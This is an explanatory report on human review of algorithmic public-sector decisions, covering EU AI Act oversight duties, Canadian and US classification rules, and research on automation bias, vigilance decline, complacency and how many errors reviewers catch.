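The AI Act approaches the reviewer through product safety. It imposes duties on systems it classes as high-risk, among them systems that evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits and systems that help officials examine asylum applications. Article 14 applies to the provider, the body that supplies the system. The provider must design it so that people can effectively oversee it, and so that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, they can:

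- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, the body that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to people's health, safety or rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

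Australia's home-care assessors cannot override the funding algorithm, so they clearly lack one of the abilities on the list, and the same design would be hard to defend in the EU. Poland's job advisers are a more difficult case because they had the authority to change the category the algorithm assigned, but too little training and support to use that authority. Under Article 26, their employer would be responsible for that. "Support" should surely include enough time to read the file, but the article does not specify how much.

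The Act also does not require the reviewer to catch any particular share of errors. For remote biometric identification, it generally requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it lets the agency decide how many people review a benefits decision.

Some of the software that officials use will fall outside these articles. The Act's recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written by people. Avola, the Dutch benefits tool, may well be one of these. A system on the high-risk list is also exempt if it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment, provided it poses no significant risk, which includes not materially influencing the outcome. This exception does not cover systems that profile people.

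A provider might argue that a tool for summarising benefit files is only preparatory, but that argument would be weak if the caseworker reads the summary instead of the file. The provider makes the first assessment itself, so an agency shouldn't take the classification on trust.

An amendment has also postponed the duties for these systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates its adoption to 29 June. The postponement was meant to allow for delays in technical standards, guidance and the appointment of national authorities, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. For high-risk systems that public authorities already use by 2 December 2027, the deadline is 2 August 2030, unless a significant design change brings it forward.

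Two neighbouring cities could therefore use similar software under different rules for more than two years, because one bought its software a month earlier. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to both throughout.

### When a person must decide

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal agencies, specifies when a person has to make the decision. It covers software that assists officials as well as software that replaces them. Before using a system, the agency fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score determines which of four levels applies to the system.

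| Level | Likely effect of the decision | Role of a person |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; reversible and brief | The system may decide alone |
| II | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone |
| III | High; difficult to reverse and ongoing | People intervene at set points and make the final decision |
| IV | Very high; irreversible and perpetual | People intervene at set points and make the final decision |

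The line between levels II and III thus determines whether the agency needs a reviewer. A decision on rent assistance could fall on either side. A wrong refusal is reversible if the city corrects it within a week, but much less so if the claimant loses her home first.

The scoring also rewards precautions by taking 15% off an agency's impact score if it scores at least 80% on the questions about safeguards. Level III starts just above 50%, so a system with a score of 55% can drop to level II, where no person has to decide. Rewarding precautions makes sense, but a wrong refusal harms the claimant equally at either level.

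The US government uses a single category, "high-impact", which it introduced in an April 2025 memo to federal agencies. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The category applies even if a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid it just by adding a reviewer. In that respect, the memo is stricter than Article 22.

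FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'* describes the duties that follow from classifying a system as high impact. The agency must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it and make sure its users have training. People affected by the decisions must have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". A review on appeal comes after the decision has taken effect, which would be too late to meet the ICO's test.

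Agencies classify their own AI uses, and their 2025 inventories vary widely. VA classed 59% of its uses as high-impact, the Justice Department 36% and Homeland Security 23%. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) classed two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact.

Some of the variation reflects what agencies do. NASA, which doesn't decide who gets benefits, listed one use out of 425. HHS is harder to explain. The year before, it put four uses in the earlier equivalent of the category, and none of them is in it now. One of these tools extracts information about the parents of children separated from their families at the border. HHS presumed this use was high-impact but then decided it wasn't, because the tool is "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and its output isn't a principal basis for a decision.

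HHS gave much the same reason for a tool that processes reports about the safety of children released from its care. In its 2024 entry for a very similar tool, HHS wrote that the tool would also recommend which reports to prioritise. The 2025 entry doesn't include this. FedScoop could not tell from the inventory whether HHS had misclassified anything, and the department did not answer its questions.

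Extraction can contribute to wrong decisions, as the VA's incomplete blood-pressure summaries suggest. If such a tool falls outside the category, these rules don't require the agency to test it or train its users. An agency should therefore classify each step by what happens to a person when the output is wrong, and check whether anyone would notice the error.

### Whether rules requiring a reviewer protect people

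Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that human oversight lets agencies "shirk accountability". For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 documents from around the world. They included laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court cases on controversial American risk assessments in criminal justice and child protection.

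Green sorted the documents by their central principle. Twenty of them, all passed or proposed laws, restrict "solely" automated decisions. Others stress that officials must have the discretion to depart from the output, and the most demanding require human involvement to be "meaningful". He found the documents through legislative searches, academic literature and news stories, so the counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide. The survey also predates the final AI Act and the new British articles.

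Green argues that all these policies assume people can oversee algorithms, although the vast majority of research suggests they can't do so reliably. The promise of oversight then makes a faulty system look acceptable, so the agency adopts software that might otherwise have met more resistance. When the software causes harm, the official who was supposed to catch the error gets the blame. On this view, weak oversight can be worse than none because it makes everyone less cautious.

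The argument depends on two empirical claims. One is that reviewers miss too many errors, which experiments and field studies can test. The other is that agencies would have rejected or improved the software if they couldn't point to a reviewer. This second claim is much harder to show, because nobody sees what an agency would have done otherwise. Australia's home-care algorithm went ahead with no power to override it, so the promise of human review isn't always what gets a system approved.

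Green's argument is strongest against rules about "solely" automated decisions, because adding a person to the decision can remove legal protections entirely. It is weaker against the US memo, under which a system can be high-impact with or without a human reviewer.

Green would allow both algorithms and human oversight, but only after agencies justify them. An agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, and show evidence that the algorithm improves human decisions and that the proposed oversight works. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, adding a human reviewer would not make it acceptable. The agency would then publish the justification, and it could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed it and a democratic process had approved it.

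Canadian agencies must already publish the results of their impact assessments, and a level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Under Article 27 of the AI Act, public bodies will have to describe their human oversight in an assessment before they first use most high-risk systems, and notify a regulator of that assessment, but they won't have to show that the oversight works or wait for permission.

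The difficulty with Green's proposal is that an agency can hardly have evidence about its reviewers before they have used the system. It would have to run a trial first, which a small city may not be able to afford. Published justifications can also turn into boilerplate, and HHS's one-line reasons aren't encouraging. Still, the requirement to publish them let outsiders compare the two years and ask what had changed.

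Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, share many of Green's doubts but look for improvements within the existing law. To their knowledge, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They find its treatment of the bias thin. The provider has to enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but reviewers can be aware of a bias and still fail to resist it.

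They also think the Act puts this duty in the wrong place. Automation bias depends partly on the system's design, which the provider controls, but also on the reviewer's motivation and the organisation around them, which the deployer largely controls. The awareness duty binds only the provider. In the hypothetical city, the software company could meet at least part of its duty by putting a warning about over-reliance on every screen, and the city could still give its caseworkers two hundred files a day. A regulator could question the caseworkers' training and support under Article 26, but that article doesn't mention automation bias.

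A duty to overcome a bias is also difficult to enforce, more so than duties about training and records. To prove that a reviewer was biased, a regulator would need to know what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and for many decisions nobody can say. An income figure can be checked against payslips, but it may be impossible to verify whether a child is safe at home, at least at the time.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards for the AI Act refer to the latest research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. They also raise the possibility of regulating the risk of bias directly. Referring to research would allow the standards to change as the evidence does, and the delay to the high-risk duties leaves more time to add such references. But the research is unsettled on what causes automation bias and how to reduce it, and a standard aimed at providers would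 still let the agency set the caseload.

Sterz and colleagues answer this pessimism by setting out when oversight can work. They argue that the overseer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, self-control and suitable intentions. By that standard, the cases in which the official could only sign were failures to provide oversight, so they don't show that people can't oversee software. Green could reply that the policies still fail if agencies rarely meet these conditions.

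The ICO's recruitment findings partly answer him. They show that a regulator can treat a decision as automated even when a person clicked to approve it, in which case a token reviewer brings the employer no legal benefit. But the ICO's criteria describe the reviewer's powers, training and conduct. A well-trained caseworker with full authority could read every file, meet all the criteria and still miss most of the errors.

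## Estimating how many errors a reviewer will catch

Before launch, an agency can estimate the software's error rate fairly well by running it on old cases. The catch rate, the share of those errors that reviewers will notice, is harder to estimate because the reviewers have never used the software. At first the agency has to use a figure from research on similar work, most of it done in flight simulators, laboratories and hospitals. The agency also needs to know how high the catch rate has to be for review to help at all.

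### The break-even point

Solved for the false override rate, the condition for review to lower the number of wrong decisions is

*f* < *ed* / (1 − *e*)

If the system errs in 5% of cases and the reviewer corrects 60% of those errors, review reduces the total number of errors only if the reviewer wrongly changes less than 3.2% of the correct outputs (0.03 / 0.95). In 10,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 300 errors, but wrongly changing one in thirty of the 9,500 correct outputs would introduce about 317 new ones.

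The table shows the highest false override rate at which review still breaks even.

| Error rate of the system | Catch rate 20% | Catch rate 40% | Catch rate 60% | Catch rate 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 15.0% | 20.0% |
| 5% | 1.1% | 2.1% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% |

These limits treat all wrong decisions as equally bad. An agency that considers a wrong refusal of rent assistance worse than a wrong payment could accept more false overrides in the claimant's favour.

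Most experiments on human review measure how often people follow wrong advice, but fewer report how often they reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both in a sample from the US Military Academy and a sample from the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both samples, they were significantly more likely to disregard correct advice than to accept wrong advice.

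These participants had already committed to an answer, so they could reject the advice by doing nothing. A caseworker who opens a drafted refusal, by contrast, has to act to disagree, so his false override rate and catch rate are probably both lower than theirs.

### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airmen who watched radar screens for German submarines missed more of them the longer they watched. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied the problem by having observers watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report its occasional double jumps. Accuracy fell steeply over the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Research Council, gives the first drop as about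 10 percent. In many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this work, considers three explanations. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from noise, become more reluctant to report one, or stop looking for a while. Reluctant or inattentive observers also raise fewer false alarms, so their false override rate falls along with their catch rate. Some recent studies that Hemmerich and colleagues cite found that only reluctance and lapses of attention were robust predictors of the decline. Mackworth found that urging people to pay close attention had no effect, but a break or feedback on their performance helped.

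Reading a case file is quite different from watching a clock hand. In experiments where people monitored between 6 and 36 sources at once, their detection rate fell little or not at all over several hours, although they missed signals throughout. Mackworth's result therefore applies best to a human on the loop, such as a supervisor who watches automatic payments go out and rarely has to stop one. Fatigue aside, there is more reason to expect a caseworker's catch rate to be mediocre all day than to drop suddenly after half an hour.

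### Complacency when a system is steady

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions and missed some of them. The share of malfunctions it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

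After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. But when monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, and the routine's reliability made no difference. People with several tasks seem to have shifted their attention away from the one that appeared to be running well without them. Boredom alone can't explain the result, since monitoring with nothing else to do is surely more boring.

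Caseworkers nearly always have other things to do, such as answering calls and meeting deadlines. If an agency measures its catch rate in a quiet room, with volunteers who have a whole morning to review twenty files, the result will probably be higher than the rate caseworkers achieve in their normal work.

Some of this reduced checking is deliberate. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of how users oversee AI agents, found that participants adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Under time pressure, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI produced its output. Checking a reliable system less is often sensible, but a reviewer judges the stakes before reading the file. Each claim looks minor to a caseworker with forty small ones, even though a claimant may lose her home over it. Some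 interviewees also said they had checked less without noticing at the time.

Believing that errors are rare can lead a reviewer to check less, even without fatigue or competing tasks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI model as the reviewer, checking drafts of company figures against the companies' financial statements. The true error rate was 30%, and the model made on average 7.2 fewer lookups when it was told the rate was 3%. This isn't evidence about people, but an agency that tells its staff a tool is "97% accurate" gives them the same kind of belief, so the figure needs to be accurate.

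### Wrong instructions and missing warnings

Researchers divide the mistakes that automation bias causes into errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong instruction.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment from her work with Kathleen Mosier on both kinds of error. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights, with 100 events that required a response, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. On six events it gave no warning, and on six others it gave a wrong instruction. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and other instruments were always accurate.

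Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, a catch rate of 59%. Students without an aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six, a catch rate of 97%. Students with the aid did worse when it gave wrong instructions. They followed an average of 3.92 of the six, a catch rate of about 35%, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Participants followed the aid most of the time even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that it was right about 81% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. They therefore believed that it failed in nearly one case in five, and they had a perfectly accurate gauge on the same screen. This result counts against the idea that reviewers only need to know about a system's limits.

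But the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84 for the others. Their gains on the routine events outweighed their losses on the twelve where the aid failed. A low catch rate therefore doesn't prove that an agency should remove the software, but it does mean that the agency can't attribute the good overall result to the reviewer.

A reviewer can follow a wrong instruction because he never opened the evidence, because he read it but gave it too little weight, or because he looked at it without taking it in. An activity log showing that he opened the employer's letter rules out only the first reason.

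The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data using suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work or when they viewed AI favourably. The Dutch city that makes caseworkers write a justification only when they depart from Avola's advice adds such work. If this finding carries over to caseworkers, the rule lowers the catch rate, though it probably lowers the false override rate too.

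### Doctors who see wrong advice

Medical studies are closer to casework because the participants are professionals judging evidence that can be ambiguous. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several. In one, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign 50 mammograms to categories of suspicion and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but twelve of the next forty were wrong.

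| Experience of the radiologist | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column gives a strict catch rate, counting only readers who rejected the wrong category and found the right one. Experience roughly doubled it, but even the best group missed more than half the errors. Sánchez points out that the readings had no consequences for patients and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. It's unclear which way this biases the figure, because real consequences might make readers more careful, while rarer errors would probably make them less careful.

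In another study, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to flag, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The students who missed unannounced events showed a similar pattern, and reviewers may do the same in any agency where software highlights the suspicious parts of a file. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

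People also follow bad advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. Supervisors who sign drafts by junior colleagues presumably miss errors for some of the same reasons. An agency should know how many errors those supervisors miss before it blames the software when reviewers catch few errors.

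Other studies report much lower figures for automation bias, partly because they use a different denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Across 560 assessments with advice, their estimates crossed a 25% threshold 67 times. In 29 cases the advice corrected a mistake, and in 38 it replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. The paper reports an automation bias rate of 7% (38 out of 560). But those 560 include every assessment where the advice was right, so 7% doesn't mean that the pathologists resisted 93% of the wrong advice. Time pressure didn't change this rate but seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

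Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, mentions a study of 40 clinicians who diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This figure has yet another denominator, so an agency can't use it as a catch rate either. To calculate one, the agency needs the number of wrong outputs that reviewers saw and the number they corrected.

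There is also good evidence that AI support helps. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload fell by 44%. This is much stronger evidence than the small studies of wrong advice, but the trial measured how well radiologists and software do together when the software is mostly right. Radiologists could have a poor catch rate and still get this result, much as the students did.

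### Checking what a language model wrote

For drafts and summaries, the most relevant trial is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians in the trial had completed 20 hours of AI training. Each worked through six written cases and could consult or ignore a language model's advice. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases, and these physicians reasoned less accurately than the others. Sánchez notes that the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped. Twenty hours was evidently not enough to solve the problem, and most caseworkers will probably get less.

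People can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial with 50 physicians, those with access to the language model GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%. The reason for this gap was not measured, but the physicians may have asked the model poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. If they did the latter, it would be unsafe to assume a false override rate near zero for expert reviewers.

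Less experienced people seem to benefit more from good AI advice and to be misled more by bad advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggestions from a model improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI outputs more often. It also cites a simulation in which 223 health professionals diagnosed less accurately with wrong advice than at baseline.

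The same review reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI helps with mammograms but not with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a flagged spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly, but it fits the other results well. In casework, it suggests that reviewers will catch a wrong wage figure with a link to the payslip far more often than a fluent paragraph that wrongly concludes the claimant "has not shown a lasting change in circumstances".

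### Fewer errors, and more of them missed

People searching for something are more likely to miss it when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. The miss rate rose four-fold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers in the laboratory can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of cases or fewer.

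Professionals show the effect too. The 2026 paper *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists trained radiologists and airport screeners among those affected and describes the effect as stubborn.

This research is in one way closer to casework than Mackworth's clock. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that the signals in vigilance experiments vanish after a moment, while a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. A case file also stays in view. People still miss rare targets when they have time to find them, partly because they become quicker to conclude that nothing is there. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) recorded how often 60 people's minds wandered during searches where 10% or 50% of trials contained a target. They concluded that mind wandering was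 the main reason people missed the rare targets. If they're right, a reviewer may spend enough time on a file to find an error and still miss it because their mind wandered.

Reviewers look for the system's errors, which become rarer as the system improves. For example, if an agency replaces a system that is wrong in 20% of cases with one that is wrong in 2%, the share of errors that reviewers catch might fall from 80% to 50% as a result.

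| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 20% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 50% |
| Errors that review removes, as a share of all cases | 16% | 1% |
| Errors that remain uncaught, as a share of all cases | 4% | 1% |
| Highest false override rate at which review breaks even | 20% | 1.0% |

Claimants are better off, because uncaught errors fall from 4% of cases to 1%. The decline in the catch rate is therefore no reason to keep the worse system. But review now corrects errors in 1% of cases instead of 16%, so the reviewer has to read 100 files to correct one mistake, up from six or seven.

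False overrides also add errors. If the reviewer wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs under both systems, the final error rate is 5.6% with the old system and just under 3% with the new one. Without review, the new system would be wrong in 2% of cases. An agency could still have good reasons to keep a human reviewer, such as discretion or accountability, but it could no longer claim that review makes decisions more accurate overall.

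The 80% and 50% figures are assumptions. Nobody has measured how caseworkers' catch rate changes as the software improves, and the baggage experiment varied the share of targets over a much wider range. We can be fairly confident about the direction of the change, but not its size.

### Loss of skill

In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to take over when the automation fails. By then the operators are out of practice. She also noticed that early automated plants benefited from operators who had once run the process by hand, which later generations would not have done.

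The most direct recent evidence in Sánchez's review comes from four Polish endoscopy centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Researchers looked only at examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

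That is a large drop for such a short time, and I would be wary of it for that reason alone if

 nothing else were in doubt. The study also had no control group, so a change in the mix of patients or the season could explain some of the difference, and it can't show whether the loss lasts.

Deskilling could happen more slowly in casework, but it could also go further. Caseworkers who used to read whole files know what an employer's letter looks like and where to find it, while someone hired after the software arrived may only ever have seen the one-page summary. A catch rate measured in the first month, with staff who used to do the whole job, may therefore be too high an estimate for later years.

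### What happens as software does more

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis to find out how people's performance changes with the degree of automation. Each experiment compared at least two degrees, which differed in stage, level or both. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions within each experiment, treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties, and calculated a rank correlation. They then averaged the correlations.

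| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Main task after the automation breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Side tasks while the automation works | 8 | +0.29 |
| Side tasks after a breakdown | 3 | 0 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

As software does more of a task, people perform better and feel less burdened while it works, but they are less aware of what is going on, and they perform worse when it fails. Onnasch and her colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall further. The evidence is strongest for the improvement in routine performance. The evidence for lower workload is weak and mixed, with two experiments showing a strong effect in the opposite direction, and the loss of awareness was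 barely statistically significant.

Performance after a breakdown fell most sharply when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared automation on either side of this change, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The team attributes this to people losing awareness of the situation when they no longer choose the action themselves. For the city, this would mean that adding a drafted refusal to the caseworker's screen is riskier than adding a better summary.

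The evidence for that advice is weaker than it seems. Judging by the results for each experiment, only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is an average of two numbers. A breakdown in these experiments also means that the automation stops completely and people have to do the task by hand, whereas a benefits tool usually fails by producing a wrong draft that looks like all the others. The meta-analysis comes closest to a catch rate in its awareness measure, which includes errors of omission and commission, and the relationship is weaker for that measure.

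A summary that replaces the file may be as risky as a recommendation, even though it belongs to an earlier stage, because the caseworker decides without seeing what the summary leaves out.

### From the cockpit to the caseworker's desk

The studies that allow a catch rate to be calculated give these figures:

| People | What the system did | Catch rate | Without the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students in a flight simulation | Gave no warning | 59% | 97% |
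| Students in a flight simulation | Gave a wrong instruction | 35% | Not measured |
| Radiologists, from least to most experienced | Suggested a wrong category | 20%, 25% and 45% | Not reported |
| Breast-screening readers | Did not flag a cancer | 39% | 71% |

Caseworkers have a large advantage over the students because they have more time. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, but a caseworker can come back to a file hours later. A caseworker can also telephone the claimant. How much this helps depends on the caseload, since ten minutes is plenty for comparing a wage with a payslip but far too little for reading a thick file.

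Casework is harder in other respects. The students could check the aid by glancing at another part of the screen, and they knew that the gauges were always right. A caseworker may need half an hour to check a summary, and the income register he checks it against may be out of date. He also gets little feedback. A pilot usually finds out quickly that the autopilot has failed, but a caseworker hears about a wrong refusal months later, and only if the claimant appeals and someone tells him. He may never hear about a wrong payment. Without feedback he can't learn which outputs to doubt, and a month without reported errors looks like evidence that the software is working.

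Motivation could lead officials to catch more errors or fewer. They care more about their claimants than students do about a simulated aircraft, and they may have to answer for mistakes, but they may also have to answer for slow work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability, which is a good reason not to apply a percentage from one workplace to another.

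For planning, it seems reasonable to assume that a reviewer will catch 20% to 60% of errors, with the lower end for outputs that are hard to check and the upper end for discrepancies visible at a glance. This range is a judgment based on a handful of small studies, none of them of caseworkers. In the earlier example, where the system made 500 errors, a catch rate of 60% left 390 wrong decisions. A rate of 40% would leave 490, almost as many as with no review, and a rate of 20% would leave 590. An agency therefore can't tell whether review does more good than harm until it knows where in this range its reviewers fall.

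## Comparing the estimate with studies of officials and other professionals

The planning range of 20% to 60% comes from experiments with students and medical staff. Hardly any of the studies of officials measured a catch rate, so comparing them with the range requires looking at what each one counted. Taken at face value, their results seem to fall both above and below the range. Dutch civil servants overrode an algorithm's score about nine times out of ten, and child-protection workers in Pennsylvania often resisted scores that a software fault had made wrong. But most bail judges in one American city did worse when they overrode an algorithm than the algorithm would have done alone.

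### A low score beside a good report

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) describes three survey experiments from the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a school board that had to let one of three new teachers go. They saw a table with a personnel officer's short assessment of each teacher and a score from 1 to 10 predicting her performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the others read that consultants had. The instructions described the scores as 95% accurate. The lowest score never went to the teacher with the worst assessment, so participants had to choose whether to believe the score or the assessment.

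| Participants | Let the lowest-scoring teacher go when an algorithm gave the score | Did so when consultants gave the score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias, meaning that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. People who followed both blindly would also show no automation bias by this measure, but few participants followed the score from either source. Someone choosing at random would have let the lowest-scoring teacher go a third of the time.

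If the personnel officer was right, 89% of the civil servants who saw an algorithm's score made the correct choice despite it, which is far above the planning range. One reason is surely that they could see the conflict, because the officer's assessment was next to the score, whereas the city's caseworker has to open a file to find the employer's letter. They also made only one decision, so they could not have become complacent after a month of good drafts. The teachers were invented, so nobody can say whether the officer or the score was right, and if the score was right, the 89% is a false override rate.

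The civil servants answered the survey in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had used an algorithm that treated nationality as a sign of risk, and had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of public bodies using algorithms. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9% followed the algorithm and 8.8% the consultants, a difference that could easily be chance. The scandal therefore probably explains why civil servants trusted the algorithm less than the consultants.

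Results like these can date quickly, and timing also complicates *What is Human in Judgment?*, the comparison of military cadets with the general public. Its 236 cadets answered in May 2025, while the 9,000 members of the public answered in 2022. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the cadets' AI training from that of three more years of AI in daily use.

### Advice that fits a stereotype

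Selective adherence means following a system's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or prior belief. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested it in their second and third experiments by giving the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname in some versions and a Dutch one in others. They analysed only the answers of participants of Dutch descent. Among citizens, 12.3% let the teacher go when the surname was Moroccan, compared with 8.6% when it was Dutch. Whether the score came from an algorithm or from consultants made no significant difference. Among civil servants the pattern reversed, at 5.0% for the Moroccan surname and 8.3% for the Dutch one.

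The evidence from the citizens is fairly weak. The difference is statistically significant at the 5% level only with a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction alone. Excluding the participants who failed questions about the task makes the difference non-significant, perhaps because too few people remain.

The civil servants' result isn't very reassuring either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination, but they acknowledge that participants may have given the answer that looked best, especially in a panel with links to the government. The experiment can't show how the same people would treat real claimants under ordinary conditions.

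Court records suggest that selective adherence does occur in real decisions. Megan Stevenson found that Kentucky judges were more likely to accept a low risk score for a white defendant than a similar score for a Black one. Another study of the state found that judges in counties with a larger white population followed the recommendations more often, which widened the racial gap statewide.

An agency can miss this pattern if it measures only the overall catch rate. Suppose the software makes 250 errors in each of two groups of claimants, and reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the first group and 50% in the second. The overall catch rate is 60%, but 125 people in the second group still receive a wrong decision, compared with 75 in the first.

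### Equal following and heavy following

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and decide how much of a loan to repay, then trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and a "fair" version left them out. The professionals then chose between two applicants twelve times, either alone or with advice from one version. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. Those with the generic version read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

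The professionals followed both versions of the software equally often. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, describes overseers as "just as likely to follow advice" from either kind of system. But they followed neither version much, so the finding does not show that professionals defer to a discriminatory system. Even when the software graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues call this reluctance to use an algorithm's advice algorithm aversion. It cost most participants money, because they would have earned more by always following either version. Participants with advice earned no more than those without it.

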